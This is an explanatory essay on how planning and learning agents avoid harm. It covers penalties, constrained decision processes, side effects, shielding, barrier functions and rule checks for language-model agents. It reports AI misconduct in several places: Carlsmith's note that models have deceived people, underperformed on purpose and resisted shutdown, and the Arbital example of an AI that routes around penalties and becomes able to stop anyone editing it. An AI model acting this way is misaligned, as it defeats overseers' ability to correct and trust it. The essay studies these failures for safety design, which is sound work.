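Acting to avoid hurt takes the most steps to learn, because the program cannot directly observe that nothing happened. It first learns that hurt follows the light, so it expects hurt the next time the light comes on. If it happens to press and the hurt doesn't come, it records the failed expectation as evidence that pressing leads to no hurt. Its confidence in that belief starts at 0.31 and rises towards 0.99 with repetition. The program combines this with the belief that hurt follows when it doesn't press, and concludes that pressing prevents hurt. From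 that it derives a goal of pressing, with a confidence of 0.79.

Xu's program reached the expected conclusion in all four situations. The food totals kept rising after cycle 80, and the hurt totals levelled off because most of the harm came from the random phase.

The tests check that the rules fit together, but they can't show much more. In each situation, one action has one possible consequence, and the beliefs used in the derivations have a frequency of 1.0. The tests include neither the mixed evidence that causes the paradox, 0.7 against 0.9, nor a button that brings both food and hurt, which would force the program to weigh a goal against an anti-goal. Xu also supplied the rule for recognising prevention, so the program only had to apply it. No second program used the old notation, so the tests can't show how often the paradox would cause trouble in practice.

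### A learner that can do nothing

A reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and penalties how much each action is worth, seems to handle these cases without separate anti-goals, as long as "do nothing" is one of its actions. Suppose each hurt carries a penalty of one point. If hurt follows 70% of presses under the light, pressing is worth −0.7 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the learner doesn't press the button. In the dark, both are worth 0, so any small penalty for pressing is enough to make it do nothing. If hurt always follows the light unless the learner presses, doing nothing is worth −1 and pressing is worth 0, so it presses. The learner always compares an action with its alternatives, whereas Xu had to add that comparison as a rule.

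Xu replies that such a learner will carry out a harmful action if every other option is worse, whereas a program that uses anti-goals acts only when an action has enough support and otherwise does nothing. This difference isn't clearly an advantage. If the trolley is rolling towards the robot, the robot should take the least damaging way out, even if every option does some damage.

Separate anti-goals are more useful when the goals keep changing. Hammer and Lofthouse point out that reinforcement learning is tied to a single reward signal, while their program learns what leads to each event it can predict, so its behaviour can change as soon as its goals do. A planning agent with a good world model can also do this by scoring the same predictions differently. The paradox is therefore mainly a danger for agents that search backwards from a target and act on whatever means they find.

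### How people learn to act and to hold back

If people learned one value for acting and another for holding back, and nothing else influenced them, they should find Xu's four situations about equally hard. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, tested the same four combinations on 47 adults. Each trial began with one of four abstract pictures. A circle then appeared on one side of the screen, and the participant had one second to press the key for that side or leave it alone. Participants could win £1 with two of the pictures and lose £1 with the other two. In each pair, one picture required a press and the other required holding back. Participants had 60 trials per picture to work out which was which. The right choice brought the better result 80% of the time, and the wrong choice brought it 20% of the time.

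Participants learned about as well from losses as from wins. But they were better at pressing to win than at pressing to avoid a loss, and better at holding back to avoid a loss than at holding back to win. This interaction was strong (*F*(1,45) = 40.15, *p* < 0.001). It suggests that people had trouble with avoidance when it required action, rather than with avoidance in general. Only 26 of the 47 participants mastered all four pictures, which meant being right at least 60% of the time overall and at least 80% in the second half.

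A model with one learned value for pressing and one for not pressing, like the reinforcement learner that can do nothing, did not reproduce this pattern. In the best model, the tendency to press was

*Q*(press) + *b* + π × *V*(picture),

where *Q*(press) is the learned value of pressing, *b* is a constant bias towards pressing, *V* is the payoff the person has come to expect from the picture, and π is the strength of its influence. A picture that can cost money has a negative *V* even for someone who always chooses correctly, because they still lose a pound one time in five. The expected loss makes them less likely to press, even when pressing is the way to avoid it. Guitart-Masip and colleagues call this influence Pavlovian, like the reflex that cuts planning short at a large loss.

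Xu takes the result as support, since acting to avoid and holding back to gain are the two situations in which the program has to learn about prevention. That support is weak because all four pictures required participants to compare pressing with not pressing, at the same odds, so nothing in the task made learning about prevention necessary for two pictures and unnecessary for the others. Participants also pressed more often than not at the start, so their default was to act, while Xu's program stays idle by default.

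Later studies mostly find the same pattern in groups. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, describe it as typical of studies that use the task, but it can weaken with practice. When 103 people repeated a game version over four weeks, most came close to perfect scores. The original task also measures individuals poorly. In an earlier study cited by Zorowitz and colleagues, the size of a person's bias correlated at only 0.10 with its size 6 to 18 months later. A redesigned game with more, shorter-lived stimuli reduced the practice effect and gave much more stable results.

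Swart and colleagues (2017) found that the bias affects learning as well as responding. People may learn more readily that an action led to a reward than that holding back led to a punishment, which would make active prevention especially hard to learn. But *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping* found similar performance under reward and punishment in a task where people had to stop one response and switch to another. This difference may arise because that task didn't begin each trial with a picture indicating both the stakes and the required response.

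### Telling a language model what not to do

A planning agent that takes instructions in ordinary language often receives avoidance goals as sentences containing "not", "never" or "except". It can fail by misreading the negation, or by reading it correctly and breaking the rule anyway.

Language models still often misread negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as without the "not". Yoon and colleagues also found that some internal components suppress "Madrid" while promoting a favoured alternative, such as "Paris", so the model in effect replaces an answer to avoid with a specific answer to give.

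The largest gap is in robotics. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One of them, π0.5, succeeded on 92.8% of ordinary instructions in simulation but on only 2.6% of matched instructions with an exclusion, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". Success meant both finishing the task and respecting the exclusion. On a real robot arm, the rates were 91.6% and 12.4%.

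These models had learned from demonstrations with positive instructions only. After π0.5 was also trained on demonstrations with negated instructions, it succeeded on 91.4% of ordinary instructions and 88.6% of negated ones. Li and colleagues got almost the same result without new demonstrations by training a few added layers to match each negated instruction to a positive one that satisfied it. Most of the gap therefore came from the robots' training data.

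Whether a model obeys a prohibition it has read correctly depends a good deal on what it would have done without it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked a small language model 2,500 questions that it had to answer in one word, and forbade the most natural answer to each. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to say it without the prohibition, and in 44% when it had been very likely to. In 27% of the failures, naming the word made the model more likely to say it.

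Models are better at avoiding something when they have other options. There are usually many ways to describe a word without using a forbidden one, but almost no alternatives when a question has one natural answer. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using certain related words, as in the party game Taboo. One small model followed the rules in 34% of its descriptions when it didn't know which words were forbidden, and in 91% when it did. Another reached 97% with step-by-step reasoning.

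Neither experiment compared prohibitions with positive instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) makes that comparison, using simulated sessions in which a model investigated a software fault. Near the start, the model read three rules about what to include in every reply, such as an incident number, and five about what to leave out, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included the incident number. Of the four models for which Gamage had data on each rule over time, three showed this difference between the two kinds of rule, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed both almost perfectly throughout.

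Gamage attributes the decline to the growing amount of text between the rules and the model's current reply. Another possible reason is that the model can copy a required incident number from its earlier replies, whereas leaving out bullet points gives it nothing to copy. Each prohibition also went against something that language models tend to do, while each requirement only added a short piece of text.

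Models' habits matter for positive rules too. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding models on many kinds of rules. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that went against its default behaviour than on the rules as a whole. They also report that failures were concentrated on rules that demanded action, the opposite of what Gamage found. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found a gap of 9.3 points between coding rules that fitted the models' habits and rules that didn't. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because a ban has to suppress a habit.

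Language models often follow "do not do X" less reliably than "do Y", but these experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from the negative wording. A fairer test would state the same rule both ways, for example "write in plain paragraphs" and "do not use bullet points", and compare the replies.

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) cites work by Rezaei and Blanco in which positive paraphrases improved models' performance on negated text. But when Li and colleagues had a separate model rewrite the robot's instructions in positive form, success on negated instructions rose only to 55.7%, and success on ordinary ones fell to 71.6%. Some prohibitions also have no short positive version. "Write in plain paragraphs" can replace a ban on bullet points, but no short phrase describes everything an agent may write without revealing a password.

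## Penalties, constraints and forbidden actions

An agent can understand a prohibition correctly and still break it if its other goals outweigh it. A designer who writes the agent's objective directly has to give the prohibition a numerical weight relative to those goals.

### The size of a penalty

Suppose a shortcut past the stairs earns the delivery robot one point and a fall loses it 100. If the robot estimates the risk of a fall at *p*, its expected score for the shortcut is 1 − 100*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 1%. At a risk of 0.9%, the expected score is a tenth of a point, so the robot takes the shortcut. After 500 such shortcuts, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.991⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

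The robot has calculated correctly. Its plan gains 500 points in saved time and loses 450 points to an expected 4.5 falls. If a fall is only 100 times as bad as a missed shortcut, the designer should be happy with this plan. The penalty fails if the designer meant "don't fall" and chose 100 because it seemed like a large number.

The designer can work out how large the penalty should have been. If no shortcut gains more than *G* points and the penalty is *P*, the robot accepts only risks below *G*/*P*, so its total risk over *N* shortcuts is at most about *NG*/*P*. To keep that below 1% for 500 shortcuts worth one point each, the penalty must be at least 50,000. The designer must know *G* and *N* in advance, however, and one delivery of urgent medicine can make *G* a hundred times larger. The risk estimates must also be accurate, but a search for the best plan tends to find plans whose risk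 the robot has underestimated.

The result changes if a fall puts the robot out of service, because it then also loses the points from its later deliveries. If it has *R* points still to earn, a 0.9% risk is worth taking only if 0.009 × (100 + *R*) is less than 1, so *R* must be below about 11. The robot would therefore take the long route for most of its service and use the shortcut only near the end.

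An infinite penalty would give the robot no basis for choosing between plans, because no honest estimate of a risk is exactly zero. Even a robot parked at reception could end up at the bottom of the stairs if a trolley hit it hard enough. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite penalty is an infinite loss, so every plan, including the null action, scores minus infinity. The designer could instead have the robot rank plans by risk and consider other gains only to break ties, but exact ties are rare. The robot would choose a plan with a risk of 1.0 in a billion over one with a risk of 1.1 in a billion, even if only the second plan delivered the parcel.

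### A limit on average harm

A constrained Markov decision process replaces the fixed penalty with a budget for harm. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step, which it counts separately from the reward, and a limit *d*. The agent looks for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in every state, that will

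maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ *d*,

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. If each fall has a cost of 1 and *d* is 0.01, the robot may have at most 0.01 falls on average.

A common way of solving this problem turns the limit back into a penalty. The agent maximises

total reward − λ × (total cost − *d*),

and the algorithm adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier. It raises λ when the average cost is above *d* and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average cost is below *d*. The designer therefore chooses how much harm to tolerate, and the algorithm finds the price that keeps the agent to it.

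For example, suppose the robot makes 500 trips, each with a shortcut worth one point. If it falls, someone puts it back on its wheels. On 100 trips the corridor is quiet and the shortcut has a 0.001% risk of a fall. On the other 400 it is crowded and the risk is 0.9%. With a limit of 0.01 expected falls in total, the robot can take all 100 quiet shortcuts, which use 0.001 of the limit, and one crowded shortcut, which uses the remaining 0.009.

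A crowded shortcut breaks even when λ is 1/0.009, or about 111. If λ is slightly lower, the robot takes all 400 crowded shortcuts and falls 3.6 times on average, and if λ is slightly higher, it takes none. No penalty by itself makes the robot take exactly one, so the best policy has to be partly random, such as taking each crowded shortcut with a probability of 1 in 400. An algorithm that adjusts λ in steps can also make it swing above and below the break-even value during training, and the agent exceeds its budget whenever λ drops too low.

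A more serious problem is that very different harms can have the same average. Each of these four plans causes £1 of damage per trip on average:

| Damage | Average per trip | Chance of more than £100 | Average over the worst 1 in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 on every trip | £1 | 0 | £1 |
| £200 on one trip in 200 | £1 | 0.5% | £200 |
| £10,000 on one trip in 10,000 | £1 | 0.01% | £1,000 |
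| £10 million on one trip in 10 million | £1 | 0.00001% | £1,000 |

A limit of £1 on the average damage allows all four plans. A designer could instead limit the probability of serious damage, for example by requiring that no more than one trip in 1,000 causes over £100 of damage. This rules out the plan that occasionally costs £200 but allows the one that can cost £10 million, because the limit doesn't depend on how far the damage exceeds £100.

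A third option is to limit the average damage over the worst outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk. A limit of £500 on the worst one in 1,000 trips allows the first two plans and rules out the last two. But when accidents are rarer than one in 1,000 trips and the other trips do no damage, this measure is the ordinary average multiplied by 1,000, so it still can't distinguish a £10,000 accident from a £10 million one that is proportionally rarer. The designer can average over a smaller share of trips, but then has to estimate how often accidents happen that the robot has probably never experienced. Constraints that must hold at every step avoid averaging, but they require the agent to know from which states it can still avoid breaking them.

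### Harms missing from the list

Penalties and constraints both require the designer to describe what the agent should avoid. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains what could happen if that description is incomplete and the agent is a powerful optimiser.

In one example, programmers build an AI to make people happy. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers more options and plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise all the drugs on the prohibited list, and it plans research into a new drug. They penalise forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign. After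 one more penalty, the AI goes back to helping landladies. Eventually it becomes capable enough to stop anyone from editing it, and notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

In each round, the AI's best plan under its objective *U* is harmful, so the programmers subtract a penalty *P* that covers that plan. Whatever made the plan score well is still part of *U*, so the new best plan is often the most similar one that *P* doesn't cover.

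A partial list of penalised plans is much less useful than it looks when an agent searches thoroughly. Suppose that 1,000 harmful plans score higher than any harmless one, and the programmers have penalised 999 of them. An agent that picked one of the 1,000 at random would almost always incur the penalty, but an agent that searches thoroughly for the highest score will find the one they missed.

According to Arbital, the problem arises when the agent's search can find a substitute for a blocked plan, there are too many possible substitutes to list, and the objective doesn't define exactly what is valuable. Noughts and crosses has so few squares that, if a program must not play in the centre, its designer can check that no other square is nearly equivalent. A chess program can recognise checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep correcting its definition of winning. An office floor is closer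 to these games than to the happiness example, since someone can walk around it and note every drop a robot might fall down.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests that an AI could learn to patch its own objective, so programmers wouldn't have to list every exception. According to Arbital, human-labelled examples are unlikely to cover every way a plan can go wrong. Arbital recommends listing the kinds of plan an agent may use and excluding everything else. An agent restricted in this way can't use a good plan that nobody thought to include.

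A commenter on the article accepts its reasoning but doubts that sensible people would build such an AI, because maximising a crude objective with improvised penalties looks hopeless from the start. On this view, designers of advanced AI should stop trying to maximise an explicitly defined objective. The objection is less convincing for ordinary planners, because their designers often combine a simple objective with a few improvised penalties.

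### Side effects of an incomplete goal

A plan can also cause harm that nobody listed, even when the agent isn't looking for a loophole. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes but the goal did not explicitly prescribe. A side effect can be harmless or even welcome.

They expect harmful side effects to become more common as planners learn their world models from data. When the same person writes the model and the goal, that person has to think about what the robot can change. Someone who writes only the goal may not realise that the robot could break a vase on the way, may not know that the model includes vases, or may misunderstand one of its terms, such as the size or weight below which an object counts as "small". The model may be unable to represent a broken vase, or may wrongly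 predict that the vase will survive. People may also expect the planner to have common sense.

A detailed model can help, because the planner can check for changes the goal doesn't mention. Planning researchers call a fact that can change, such as "the gate is open", a fluent. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues) counts a fluent as a side effect if it is true after the plan but was neither true at the start nor part of the goal. A fluent that was true at the start and has become false can count too. A plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan has strictly fewer of these changes.

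Counting changes treats them all alike, so closing a gate is as bad as breaking a vase. It also discourages an agent from acting to prevent harm, since closing the gate is a change the goal didn't ask for. Klassen and colleagues therefore also consider how a plan affects others. In one of their examples, a truck drives to a factory and leaks oil, which blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The planner can minimise the number of goals the animals can no longer reach by any means, or the number they fail to reach if they follow particular policies. A plan that cleans up some of the oil does better than one that drives straight to the factory.

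These two measures can give different results for the stair gate. When the gate is closed, a person who wants to use the stairs can still reach that goal by opening it. But a person whose policy is to walk straight ahead without opening gates will not reach it. The second measure therefore requires information about people's habits as well as their goals.

The researchers built the oil example by hand and put the relevant facts into the model, so it doesn't show that a planner with a learned model would notice the oil. Other planners ask a person which features of the world they may change, or offer several plans to choose from. The person may then spot an effect that the model can't represent, but this requires someone to be available to look. Even a full list of physical changes can leave out how those changes affect people. For example, a household robot may rearrange the kitchen cupboards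 without damaging anything, but its owner can no longer find a cup.

### Motives for rejecting an action

Designers can also forbid actions instead of outcomes. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the safety of advanced AI will depend heavily on motives to reject certain kinds of action. An AI with such a motive against lying rejects any action it judges to involve lying. It isn't trying to minimise the number of lies, so it would refuse to lie now even if it predicted that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later.

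Carlsmith thinks a motive to reject certain types of action can tolerate more error than a long-term goal can. In his analogy, a slightly wrong concept of a cat is good enough to recognise cats in most photos, but an optimiser that uses it to create the most cat-like image possible may produce something that isn't a cat. Similarly, an AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty might still reject nearly all the lies that matter in practice. Pursuing a long-term outcome also gives an AI a reason to gain power, while rejecting a type of action doesn't by default.

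A rule about actions is also easier for the delivery robot to check, because the robot can measure its distance from the stairs but can only estimate its chance of falling. But the rule covers only passive avoidance, so the robot needs a separate goal for dealing with the rolling trolley.

Carlsmith accepts that useful AIs will sometimes have to pursue long-term goals, which will work against these motives. An AI that refuses to lie might find a way to take power without lying, just as the AI in the happiness example kept finding substitutes for heroin. It might also build a second AI that is willing to lie. If an AI has a great many ways to gain power, ruling out some achieves little, so he also wants developers to limit the options open to it.

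The motives also need the right weight. An AI with a weak motive against lying will lie when the stakes are high enough. An absolute prohibition may instead lead it to fixate on the tiny chance that something it says will count as a lie. If it has several absolute prohibitions, every available action might break one of them, unless doing nothing is always safe. Carlsmith therefore prefers motives with a large but finite weight. The size of the penalty is then a problem again, although the AI can apply the penalty to something it can observe more directly.

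As Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, developers also can't safely and directly test whether an AI would reject a dangerous option, because a real test would have to make that option available. They have to test the AI where it can do no serious harm and hope it behaves the same way elsewhere. Carlsmith thinks this could work for AIs of intermediate ability, but considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the strange motives of an AI more intelligent than humans.

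### Searching fewer plans

Another proposal is to build an agent that doesn't search for plans that would fool its rating method. This would be simpler for the designer than protecting the rating method from the agent's own search. If an agent considers every possible plan and picks the one with the highest rating, the method has to be right about all of them, including the plans most likely to fool it.

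Planning doesn't require an exhaustive search. Someone who thinks of three ways to get to work and takes the one that seems best is rating plans, but isn't looking for the highest-rated plan imaginable. An agent's goal also affects which plans it has reason to choose. A robot that wants the porter to rate its deliveries highly has a reason to make the porter believe a parcel has arrived, even if it hasn't. A robot that wants the parcel to be in room 12 has no such reason, and it also has a reason to avoid plans that would mislead its own judgement.

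One objection is that whatever generates the three plans may itself be flawed. If the designer mistakenly rewarded the robot in training for leaving parcels outside the door, it may aim to leave them there, however few plans it considers. The designer could restrict it to plans that people have already tried, but would then lose the benefit of new ones. A rating method also only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't find a plan that exploits its errors.

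The case against searching every possible plan is strong when the agent is very capable and its ratings of plans are imperfect. But it doesn't show that giving an agent the right aims is any easier than giving it accurate ratings.

### Aiming for a target range

An agent could also aim for a target instead of trying to get as much as possible. SatisfIA, a research project on such agents, calls this target an aspiration. One example is an average of three apples per shopping trip. This is stricter than asking for at least three, which an agent could satisfy by buying as many apples as possible.

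In the project's example, an agent at home can walk to the market, take public transport or stay in. Walking always gets it there, but public transport has only a two-in-three chance of getting it there in time. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest average number of apples it could get with each action: 3 and 6 for walking, 2 and 4 for public transport, and 0 for staying in.

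If the target is three apples and the agent takes public transport, the target lies halfway between 2 and 4, the lowest and highest averages it can then achieve. When the agent reaches the market, it can get 3 or 6 apples, so it adopts a new target of 4.5, halfway between them. It meets this on average by tossing a coin between one pack and two. If it arrives too late, it gets nothing. The overall average is ⅔ × 4.5 + ⅓ × 0 = 3. SatisfIA proves that this method always meets the target on average, as long as the target is achievable and the world model is correct.

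The agent in this example comes home with none, three or six apples, each a third of the time. It could have walked and bought one pack of three every time. Both plans average three apples, so a target for the average doesn't distinguish between them. A limit on average harm has the same weakness. SatisfIA gives a more alarming example, in which an agent has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could meet the target on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

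SatisfIA's algorithm is meant to avoid such extremes by choosing intermediate actions. Often only one policy achieves the maximum, but many usually meet a target, so the designer can choose among them for safety. The project plans to add general safety criteria, such as how much a plan changes the world or how unusual it is. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the method to several measures, so a designer could set one range for deliveries and another for damage.

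The same paper explains how to make the single-measure version behave like a quantiliser, an agent that picks at random from the best-rated share of some ordinary set of plans. Suppose one ordinary plan in 100,000 is harmful but has the highest rating. A maximiser will choose it every time, while a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% will choose it at most one time in 1,000. A list of forbidden plans is also more useful to a quantiliser, because a quantiliser doesn't search for harmful plans that the list leaves out. Over 500 trips, however, a risk of one in 1,000 per trip gives a 39% chance of choosing the harmful plan at least once.

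These guarantees depend on demanding assumptions. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* requires programmers to write the decision rule by hand, which excludes agents that consist of a single large neural network. It also assumes a good world model, and it leaves open how to stop an agent from getting another system to maximise something on its behalf. In 2024 the researchers described the project as exploratory and without clear conclusions.

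### Current agents that exceed their limits

The most capable agents in 2026 are mostly built around large neural networks, so their developers can't rely on a hand-written decision rule. Instead, developers train the models to respect limits and state many of those limits in words. In benchmarks by Huang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, coding models and robots often broke such rules when the rules went against their habits or training.

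Carlsmith notes that AI models have proved willing to deceive people, underperform on purpose and resist shutdown. He thinks they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as trying to be helpful or to finish the task. When a model does these things to finish a task, the problem resembles a penalty that is too small, because finishing counts for more than obeying the constraint.

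He also warns against counting only the failures. Fairly simple training has made models behave well in most situations, including some unlike those in training, and this gives him hope for more capable systems. But good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence about rare failures.

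## Computing the states from which harm can still be avoided

A robot that starts braking at the top of a staircase will fall, because it can't stop in time. To satisfy a constraint at every time step, an agent has to know beforehand which states still allow it to do so. If the agent's model has a finite number of states, a program can compute these exactly. An agent that stays within them never reaches a forbidden state, as long as the model is right. A limit on expected cost doesn't guarantee this, since it allows some harm. To get the guarantee, the designer needs a model that covers everything that might happen.

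### Safety and liveness

In temporal logic, the avoidance goal "never B" becomes □¬B, which means "at all times, not B". *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes a ban on collisions as □(¬COLLIDE).

Computer scientists call such a condition a safety property. Leslie Lamport introduced the term in 1977 for proofs about computer programs, together with its counterpart, the liveness property. Roughly, a safety property requires that bad things don't happen, and a liveness property requires that good things do. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider published a formal definition of liveness in 1985. The difference lies in what a finite record can prove:

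- Every run that breaks a safety property does so at some identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it.
- A liveness property never rules out a finite record, because some continuation of the record would still satisfy it.

"Never fall down the stairs" is a safety property. A log that records a fall proves that the robot has violated it, but no log can prove that the robot will never fall. "Eventually reach room 12" is a liveness property. No log can prove that the robot has violated it, because the robot might still arrive even after a week of failed attempts. Adding a deadline, as in "reach room 12 within ten minutes", makes it a safety property, because a log of ten minutes without an arrival proves a violation. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a run combines a safety property with a liveness property, as "reach room 12 without falling" does.

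Any violation of a safety property happens at a particular step, so a program that watches the agent can enforce the property by blocking that step, as long as the agent still has a safe alternative. Blocking steps can't enforce a liveness property, because no single step violates one.

Some safety properties depend on what happened earlier. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. A program can handle this by adding a timer to the state, so that closing the valve too early leads to a forbidden state.

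### Working backwards from the forbidden states

The calculation starts with the set of forbidden states. It adds every state in which each available action may lead into the set, and repeats this until a round adds nothing. If D₀ is the set of forbidden states, each round computes

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {*s* : every action available in *s* may lead to a state in Dₖ}.

The states the process adds are the doomed states, and those left over form the safe set. If the number of states is finite, the process must stop, because every round except the last adds at least one state.

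Suppose the floor between the corridor and the stairs slopes towards the top step and is slippery. The delivery robot's model has six states:

| State | What each action may lead to |
|---|---|
| Reception | Wait: reception. Drive left: mail room. Drive right: corridor |
| Mail room | Wait: mail room. Turn back: reception |
| Corridor | Turn back: reception. Drive on: slope |
| Slope | Brake: slope or top step. Drive on: top step |
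| Top step | Brake: slope or bottom of the stairs. Drive on: bottom of the stairs |
| Bottom of the stairs | Forbidden |

The rounds go as follows.

1. The set starts as {bottom of the stairs}. At the top step, driving on leads there and braking may lead there, so the top step joins.
2. The set is now {bottom of the stairs, top step}. On the slope, driving on leads to the top step and braking may lead to it, so the slope joins.
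3. The set is now {bottom of the stairs, top step, slope}. In the corridor, driving on leads to the slope, but turning back leads only to reception, so the corridor stays out. Reception and the mail room each have at least one action that stays clear of the set. Nothing changes, and the calculation stops.

The safe set is reception, the mail room and the corridor. The calculation also determines which actions the robot may take. In the corridor it may turn back but not drive on, even though driving on doesn't lead directly to a fall.

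Like regression planning, this method searches backwards, but it starts from the harm and ends with a set of states to stay in. It doesn't need separate rules for passive avoidance and active prevention. If a trolley is rolling towards the robot, standing still may lead to a fall, but shutting the gate prevents it. The state is therefore safe, and the method permits shutting the gate but not standing still.

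Researchers often describe the calculation as a game in which the environment chooses events and the agent chooses responses. The agent wins if it never enters a forbidden state. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), a state counts as safe if the agent has a strategy from that state that avoids forbidden states whatever the environment does.

This worst-case view ignores probabilities. If braking on the slope fails once in a million attempts, the slope counts as doomed, just as it would if braking failed every time. If the model allows a runaway trolley to hit the robot anywhere on the floor, every state is doomed, so the safe set is empty. The designer has to leave the least likely events out of the model to get a useful answer, and the guarantee then doesn't cover them.

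### Braking distances and barrier functions

Position and speed vary continuously, so a program can't list every combination. For simple movements, physics can give the safe set directly. A robot that moves at speed *v* and can brake at a rate of *b* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. At 2 m/s, with braking of 1 m/s², it needs 2 metres. If it is driving straight at the stairs and is 1.5 metres from the top step, it is already outside the safe set, although it is still on level floor, because even with full braking it will reach the step at 1 m/s.

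Control engineers describe such a safe set with a barrier function, which is positive or zero in safe states and negative elsewhere. If *d* is the distance to the top step, a suitable function for the robot is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*),

the distance that would be left over if the robot braked as hard as it could from now on. At 1.5 metres and 2 m/s, *h* is −0.5. At 3 metres it is 1.

The robot stays safe if it starts with *h* at zero or above and every action meets the condition

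d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*.

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes under the action the robot is considering. On the right, *h* is the current margin, and α is a positive number the designer chooses to limit how quickly the robot may reduce the margin. When the margin is large, the robot may approach the stairs quickly. As the margin shrinks, the rate at which the robot may reduce it also falls, reaching zero when the margin is zero. The margin can therefore shrink no faster than exponentially, so it never becomes negative.

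For this robot, with *b* at 1 m/s² and an acceleration of *u*, the condition is *u* ≤ α*h*/*v* − 1. At 3 metres and 2 m/s, a cautious α of 1 per second requires the robot to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, while an α of 4 lets it speed up at as much as 1 m/s². At 2 metres and the same speed, the margin is zero and the robot has to brake fully whatever α is. A filter can check each acceleration the planner outputs and replace any that breaks the condition with the nearest permitted one.

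The hard part is finding an *h* for which the robot has at least one action that meets the condition in every state classified as safe by *h*. Distance alone would not work, because it is still positive at 1.5 metres, when the robot can no longer stop. For a braking robot, a suitable function can be derived in one line of physics, but for a walking robot or a car in traffic, finding one can be a research problem.

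### Shielding a learner

A planner can discard plans that leave the safe set, but a learning program needs another safeguard because it has to try actions before it knows what they do. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed putting a filter, called a shield, between the learner and its environment. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after the learner replaces only the unsafe actions it chooses.

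One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. After opening or closing the valve, the controller must leave it that way for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, most of them safe. The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. Within these limits, the learner can still learn how to save energy.

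Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on this tank and in three other simulations. On the tank, learners with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In another simulation, a robot on a grid had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls and, in one version, without staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Only unshielded learners were penalised for breaking these rules. A very large penalty for unsafe actions kept an unshielded learner from reaching the best score. When a simulated car learned to drive around a block, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the video game *Seaquest*, where a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the score.

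In these tests, the researchers gave the shield an exact model of the grids, and in *Seaquest* it read the oxygen level from the simulator while the learner saw only the screen. The results therefore show that a shield can work without slowing learning down, but not how often a real robot's model would be accurate enough.

A shielded learner may also never learn to act safely without the shield. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer can give the learner the reward for the replacement, but then the learner has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions. The designer can instead punish the learner for the unsafe choice, but this does not guarantee that it will stop. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

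Later work has tried to reduce how much must be computed beforehand. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a way to compute shields while several agents are running. It also cites experiments in which rewards derived from safety rules failed to keep multiple agents safe, which is a reason to use a shield as well as a reward.

### Rule checks for language-model agents

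Designers of agents that book flights or run code rarely have a complete list of states. Many instead put software between the language model and its tools to check each proposed action against written rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. One rule is triggered when the agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient is not a verified family member, the user has to confirm the transfer. Other possible responses are to stop, carry out a prepared action or have the model reconsider.

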